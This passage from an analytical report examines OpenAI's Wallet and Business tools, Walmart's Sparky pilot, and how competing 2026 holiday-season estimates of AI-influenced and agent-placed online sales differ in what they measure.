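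Walmart has good reasons to accept the Wallet anyway. It would pay OpenAI no commission, at least at first, and it already takes the three networks' cards. It would get its checkout back but lose the shopper's attention. Walmart can suggest an HDMI cable or show an advert when a person follows a link to its website, and Sparky can make suggestions when the person opens it in ChatGPT. A dot with a list of two items may ignore these suggestions and adverts.

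### Business Hub and Business Agents

On 10 November, three days before the Wallet, OpenAI launched a set of tools called Businesses in ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) relayed a report that described the tools as a shift towards helping people find companies and products after checkout in the chat had ended. That was a fair reading of the tools, but OpenAI also returned to payments within days.

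The first tool, Business Hub, lets a company claim its profile in ChatGPT and correct its details, prices and stock. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* that verified companies can also see how often they are mentioned in ChatGPT, how many visits it sends to their websites, and which topics often come up in those conversations. OpenAI doesn't share the chats themselves.

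These counts would have been useful during Walmart's pilot, when only OpenAI could count the people who saw a product. If the Hub reports that ChatGPT mentioned a shop 10,000 times and sent it 500 visitors, and 25 of them bought something, the shop can calculate that 5% of visits and 0.25% of mentions led to a sale. It still can't calculate what share of the people shown a particular product bought it, because one person may see several mentions, and a mention of the shop may have nothing to do with the product that sold.

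The second tool, Business Agents, is closer to Sparky. A shopper who sees a business in one of ChatGPT's answers can open its profile and chat with an agent that answers questions using the company's product details. ChatGPT labels this conversation and keeps it separate from its own answers. The shopper buys on the company's website. The agent must identify itself as AI, avoid pressure tactics, and get the shopper's explicit approval before sharing personal data.

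Like Sparky in ChatGPT, a Business Agent lets the retailer answer questions about its products and leaves payment to the retailer's system. But Walmart built Sparky itself, over a year or more, and can improve it with what it knows about its stores and customers. Sparky also works with a customer's Walmart account and basket. OpenAI has announced nothing similar for Business Agents, which seem better suited to answering questions about a product than to managing a weekly shop.

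That may be enough for a small company. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT* that both tools are free at launch. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, Business Agents are at first available only to eligible online shops and online service companies in the United States. A handmade soap shop could offer its own assistant in ChatGPT without hiring anyone to build an app. Previously, only larger retailers could realistically offer one.

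OpenAI bans adverts inside apps such as Walmart's, but a company can pay for an advert in ChatGPT that opens a chat with its Business Agent. OpenAI had been testing these adverts since September. It says payment doesn't affect how often ChatGPT recommends a business. Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from shopping without taking a commission on sales. By August its advertising sales had reached an annualised rate of more than $1 billion.

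### The case that the Wallet fixes the pilot's faults

The Wallet avoids most of the design problems that Danker and other retailers complained about, largely because it leaves the merchant's checkout unchanged. Retailers' websites already have the coupons, store pickup and loyalty schemes that Instant Checkout lacked, and a dot can in principle use any of them. It can also order a television and a cable together if it infers that the buyer will need the cable.

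Shoppers also have less to type. They add a card once and can then use it at every shop that accepts the agent, including shops they have never bought from. Sparky, by contrast, saves retyping only for people who already have details saved at Walmart.

The split basket is harder to fix. A dot that orders as a guest starts a new basket, as Instant Checkout did, so the customer may get the extra box and the shipping charge. To use the existing basket, the dot needs access to the customer's account at the shop. Linking accounts as Sparky does would solve this at Walmart, but every other shop would have to agree to give the dot the same kind of access.

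The card networks may also reassure people who were unwilling to pay inside a chatbot. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* argued in June that the Visa partnership handed the work OpenAI had struggled with, including fraud and disputes, to a company built for it. Sherri Haymond of Mastercard said similarly at the launch that an agent's purchase should "strengthen, not bypass" the trust built into payments. Shoppers already rely on the card networks when they buy from an unfamiliar website.

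### The case that trust is still the problem

The Wallet hides the card from the agent and the shop, but the shopper still has to give the card details to a service run by OpenAI. Engadget, cited by Inquisitr, saw some risk in that. Steele expects some customers to be reluctant, since they have heard many stories of AI making things up and OpenAI has admitted that its models committed security breaches. There are a few more safeguards now than in 2025, but shoppers who refused to type a card number into ChatGPT then may well refuse again.

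Face ID can show that the cardholder approved a $65 order, but not that the dot chose a good protein powder or looked for a lower price. Visa's Jack Forestell said in June that moving from recommendations to purchases requires "a whole different level of trust". Much of that trust concerns the agent's judgement, which a payment token doesn't improve.

Shoppers can check the dot's work before approving a purchase, but the more carefully they check, the less time it saves them. This was Lipsman's objection to agents that need constant approval. OpenAI plans to address this by eventually letting people delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time. For example, a customer might allow a dot to spend up to $40 a month on household supplies. This would save more effort, but in most surveys it is the arrangement people like least.

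The Wallet does more for merchants than for shoppers who are wary of letting software buy for them. It removes the expensive integration and the commission, and it should make disputes easier to settle if merchants can obtain the record of the shopper's approval. It also makes payment safer for shoppers, but their decision about whether to let software do the buying is much the same as before.

Early sales won't settle how much that decision matters. Pro subscribers already pay OpenAI, usually by card, and those who use dots have already chosen to let an agent do things for them, so they are probably among the people least worried about paying through ChatGPT. Strong sales to them would be little evidence of how the average Walmart customer would behave, although weak sales would be a bad sign.

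The Wallet allows a fairer test than Walmart's pilot did. When people ask a dot to find a product, OpenAI could randomly offer them either a purchase with the Wallet or a link, and both groups would use the same checkout on the shop's website. If the dot could also use the shopper's existing basket, and OpenAI counted approved orders that the shop declined, any remaining difference between the groups would come mainly from how people feel about letting an agent buy for them.

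## The 2026 holiday season: how much AI-led shopping sold

Estimates of AI-led sales around Thanksgiving 2026 range from a fifth of all online sales to one order in 6,150. They can all be right because they measure different things.

The largest figure comes from Salesforce, which sells software to retailers. On 19 November it forecast that AI and AI agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide between 24 and 30 November, or 21% of the total, according to 观点网's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额3570亿美元* (2026). The smallest, in Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026), covers only orders that AI agents placed. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) uses a definition between these two, counting visits to a shop's website that start with a click on an AI service's link.

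| What the estimate counts | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sales that AI influenced | A shop's website recommends a lid to go with a saucepan, and the customer buys it | 21% of online sales worldwide (forecast) |
| Visits from AI services | A shopper follows ChatGPT's link to a shop | Up 91% on Cyber Monday in the United States |
| Orders that AI agents placed | An agent fills in the checkout page and pays | About one in 6,150 on Black Friday |

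### The fifth of sales that AI "influenced"

Salesforce defines influence broadly. In its release on the same week in 2025, it included product recommendations and customer service chats. Online shops were recommending products automatically long before ChatGPT existed.

Salesforce's own numbers suggest that chatbots account for little of the total. The $75.8 billion was 13% more than the year before, which implies about $67 billion in 2025. Total online sales that week were $336.6 billion, according to TechIntelPro's *AI Drives Record $336.6B Cyber Week Sales, Salesforce Data Reveals* (2025), so AI's share was already 20%. It was forecast to rise by only about one percentage point, although Salesforce found that AI traffic to retail websites had grown 104%. If sales through chatbots also doubled and no other kind of AI influence shrank, chatbots could have accounted for at most about $9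 billion of the $67 billion.

The headline of The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) calls the $75.8 billion "AI-driven sales", which is a stronger claim because it suggests that AI caused the purchases. A customer who came for a particular saucepan and bought it after seeing it recommended might well have bought it anyway.

Salesforce collects the data from more than 1.5 billion shoppers in over 89 countries through its own commerce, marketing and customer service software, according to *Canadian Online Sales Surge 8.9% on Cyber Monday* (Rivett, 2026). The sample is very large but not random. Salesforce also sells retailers the AI agents whose influence it is measuring.

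### Visits that began in a chatbot

Adobe's definition is much closer to what Walmart cares about. The company's data cover more than a trillion visits to US retail sites and 100 million products. Adobe has a commercial interest too, since it sells retailers analytics and a system for serving both people and AI agents.

On Cyber Monday, visitors from AI services behaved very differently from other visitors, and the gap had widened considerably since 2025.

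| AI visits compared with other visits | Cyber Monday 2025 | Cyber Monday 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits ending in a purchase | 17% higher | 72% higher |
| Revenue per visit | 35% higher | 103% higher |
| Time spent browsing | 36% more | 94% more |
| Pages viewed | 2% more | 47% more |
| Chance of leaving immediately | 29% lower | 51% lower |

The first two rows imply that orders from AI visitors were about 18% larger than other orders in 2026, so most of the extra revenue came from more people buying.

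There are two possible explanations for the higher conversion rate. Chatbots may have become better at sending people to products they want, or they may now answer so many questions themselves that fewer undecided people click. Suppose 100 people follow a link to a shop and three buy something. If a better chatbot satisfies 40 of the people who wouldn't have bought anything before they click, the shop makes the same three sales from 60 visits. Its conversion rate rises from 3% to 5% without any increase in revenue.

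AI visits grew overall, so the second explanation can be at most partly right. If other visits converted at the same rate as in 2025, Adobe's figures imply that the number of orders from AI visits nearly tripled.

Growth in AI visits is slowing, though. Adobe's figure of 1,373% over two years means that visits multiplied almost 15-fold. Since they nearly doubled in the past year, they must have grown almost eightfold the year before. Rijo's *Adobe puts US online holiday spend at $275.1 billion, up 6.7%* (2026) had reported growth of 130% alongside Adobe's September forecast. Salesforce's US figure was lower, at 67%, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026).

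Adobe's result also depends on which visits it compares with AI visits. Its non-AI group includes visits from social media, email and paid search, which can convert at very different rates. MediaPost's *AI Holiday Rush* reports a Salesforce finding from the 2025 season that shoppers from AI search converted nine times as often as shoppers from social media. Both that finding and Adobe's much smaller 72% could describe the same shop. The rates below are made up.

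| Where the visit came from | Visits | Buyers | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 3,000 | 12 | 0.4% |
| Paid search | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| Email | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| All three together | 10,000 | 212 | 2.1% |
| AI services | 100 | 3.6 on average | 3.6% |

At this shop, visitors referred by AI are nine times as likely to buy as those from social media and 70% more likely than the average visitor, but less likely than people who click a link in the shop's emails.

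Adobe's release gives shares of online revenue for paid search (31.5%), affiliates and partners (25.1%) and social media (4.5%), but not for AI. If AI supplied 1% of visits at twice the revenue per visit, it would bring in about 2% of revenue. AI may therefore still be a small sales channel, even though its conversion figures are good.

### One shopper in five, and growth that was 69% faster

On 3 December, The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reported that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, and that brands with their own AI shopping agents grew sales 69% faster than traditional retailers. Both figures probably come from Salesforce, which had published very similar figures earlier.

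The first figure is easy to confuse with Salesforce's fifth of sales, but it is more likely a survey result, because a shop's records can't show where a customer started looking. Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week* reports that in a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians, 20% said AI was now the first stop in their shopping. With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be 3 or 4 points higher or lower. The article also gives an unrelated figure, predicting that AI agents will influence one in five purchases.

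One in five is believable as a survey answer. Manic reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose, but that could include people who started on Amazon and later asked ChatGPT about the reviews.

The 69% compares growth rates. If traditional retailers' sales grew 5%, growth that was 69% faster would be about 8.5%, not 69%. Two weeks earlier, Salesforce had put the growth of brands with shopping agents at seven times that of other brands, which would be 35% on the same assumption. In 2025, its figure for retailers using Salesforce's own agents was 32% faster growth, which would be 6.6%.

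Ratios of growth rates can vary this much when one group hardly grows. A brand growing at 3.5% grows seven times as fast as one at 0.5%, a difference of only three percentage points. The two growth rates would be far more useful than the ratio.

Even with both rates, the agents might explain little of the gap, because the brands that have them probably differ from the rest in several other ways, most simply in what they sell. Adobe found that US online sales of electronics grew 13.5% on Cyber Monday and sales of furniture 8.2%, so electronics sales grew 65% faster. If the brands with agents all sold electronics and the others all sold furniture, that alone would produce nearly the whole gap. No sample is that lopsided, but a milder imbalance is quite likely.

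A popular product can also raise a single brand's sales. MediaPost names SharkNinja, the maker of Shark vacuum cleaners, among the brands that used their own agents in the 2025 season. Adobe's list of popular products on Cyber Monday 2026 includes a new Shark robot vacuum and a Shark hair styler. Most people who wanted the hair styler would have bought it with or without an agent on the website.

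A company may also have installed a shopping agent because it was already growing and could afford one, and it probably spent more on advertising, delivery and a faster website at the same time. To separate the agent's effect from the effects of prior growth and other spending, Salesforce could compare brands that installed an agent just before the season with similar brands that had signed up but were still waiting for theirs.

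Constructor, which sells search and shopping agents to online retailers, compared shoppers instead of companies. The Agile Brand Guide's *From Finding Deals to Filling Carts* (2026) reports that Constructor found people who used a retailer's agent over the holiday weekend were three times as likely to buy as those who didn't, and their orders were 13% larger. This comparison has the same selection effect as Walmart's comparison of baskets with and without Sparky, and a chat window alone is very unlikely to have tripled the purchase rate.

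### Orders that agents placed

Very few people let an AI agent buy for them. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Over the same days in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. Based on those figures, agents handled about one dollar in 2,000, or less if Stripe's total has grown since.

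That fits Manic's one order in 6,150 reasonably well. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) puts the average agent order at $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. If Stripe's orders were similar in size, agents placed about one in 4,400 of them.

Adobe's total for Cyber Monday was $15.6 billion, while Salesforce was projecting $14.6 billion (D'Innocenzio and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Cyber Monday on track to set online spending record*). The gap between those figures is about 50 times the $20 million.

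Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, reports that orders completed by AI agents on its merchant network were running at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. It counts only orders that an agent handles for the shopper from finding the product to paying. The growth is real, but it started from almost nothing. If agents now place one in 6,150 orders on Forter's network, a 197-fold rise would mean they placed roughly one in 1.2 million a year earlier.

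Forter's other figures tell more about how agents buy:

- Agents placed 16 times as many orders as in the first week of September.
- Meta's Muse placed 53% of them, according to The Agile Brand Guide.
- Only 20% of agents' orders in Thanksgiving week went through a commerce protocol, the kind of standard that Instant Checkout ran on.

The remaining 80% presumably went through shops' ordinary checkout pages, which supports OpenAI's choice in November to build a wallet that works on merchants' existing websites. The first users of agents are spending an average of $218 per order, over twice the usual amount. This is surprising because Lipsman had argued that people would be least willing to delegate purchases where a mistake costs more. These users may have more money than most shoppers, or use agents for long shopping lists.

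The total was small, and Brian Stempeck of Evertune, a startup that tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing". Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, replied that the technology was three months old and that people who tried it were coming back. Stripe earns money from payments, so it has a reason to be patient, but his point about timing is reasonable. Shoppers' reluctance and blocked access both limited sales. Amazon, the country's largest online shop, had been blocking Muse, the agent that placed most of the orders, since September.

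Shoppers are still reluctant to let AI buy for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Shopify had called this the first holiday season of the agentic era, while Wahba called it "more dress rehearsal than debut". If "agentic" means that an agent does the buying, Wahba's description fits the sales much better.

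### Stanley 1913 and growth from a small base

Shopify's phrase comes from *Welcome to the first holiday season of the agentic era*, an article Anita Little wrote for the company. The article appeared by 12 November, so it can't describe Thanksgiving sales. It reports that 65% of shoppers use AI to discover products, and that this favours independent brands. Those brands are Shopify's customers, and Shopify offers to make their products visible in chatbots.

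Shopify's merchant examples include the drinkware company Stanley 1913, where orders from AI referrals grew fivefold. Without the number of orders, it is hard to tell how much Stanley sold this way. If the company took 100,000 orders in both periods, for example, a rise from 200 AI-referred orders to 1,000 would increase their share from 0.2% to only 1%.

Some of the growth also came from the general increase in people using ChatGPT and its competitors. Adobe's Cyber Monday figures imply that the average US retailer's orders from AI visits nearly tripled in a year. Stanley's fivefold rise is still above average if it covers a similar period. But Shopify chose its examples to promote its service, so it was unlikely to pick a merchant whose AI orders had only doubled.

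### How Walmart's AI visitors fit with the pilot

PYMNTS reported that by 8 December Walmart was finding that people who came to it through AI shopping agents were more inclined to buy, which agrees with Adobe's figures. This is consistent with the pilot's one-third ratio because that ratio includes everyone who saw a product in ChatGPT, even if they never reached Walmart.

Suppose ChatGPT shows 10,000 people a link to a $60 blender and another 10,000 a "Buy" button for it, and 5% of the first group follow the link.

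| | People shown the blender | Visits to Walmart | Buyers | Buyers per person shown | Buyers per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 10,000 | 500 | 30 | 0.3% | 6% |
| "Buy" button | 10,000 | None needed | 10 | 0.1% | Not applicable |

If 3% of Walmart's other visitors buy something, the visitors from ChatGPT are twice as likely to buy. Walmart can then truthfully report that it gets excellent customers from AI, even though the button in this example sells a third as many blenders as the link.

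A shopper can also be ready to buy but not want to pay in the chat. Many of the 500 people have compared blenders, read ChatGPT's summary of the reviews and picked one before they click. Paying in the chat would still have drawbacks for them, such as the separate order. Better chatbots could therefore keep raising the conversion rate on Walmart's site without making shoppers more willing to pay inside ChatGPT.

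The December finding isn't evidence about Sparky inside ChatGPT either, unless Walmart counts opening Sparky as an arrival. Counting those openings would probably lower the rate, because someone who opens Sparky out of curiosity is less committed than someone who follows a link to a particular blender.

Adobe and Walmart compare the conversion rates of AI visitors and other visitors but don't give the rates themselves. The *Marketing Science* study put the conversion rate for visits from ChatGPT at about 1.1% in 2025.

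The study's figure is probably out of date. In Adobe's data, the advantage of AI visits over other visits grew by about half between the last two Cyber Mondays. If the study's rate had risen by the same proportion, only about 1.6% of visits would now end in a sale. The rate on Cyber Monday was probably higher because discounts make people more likely to buy, but a holiday rate wouldn't be a good guide to an ordinary week.

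PYMNTS's headline describes the finding as an opening for Walmart to gain market share. To gain share this way, Walmart needs AI to bring it sales that would otherwise have gone to another shop, and a high conversion rate can't establish that. Someone who used to find vacuum cleaner bags at Walmart through Google may now ask ChatGPT and follow its link. That purchase raises the conversion rate of AI visits and slightly lowers Google's, but Walmart's total sales don't change.
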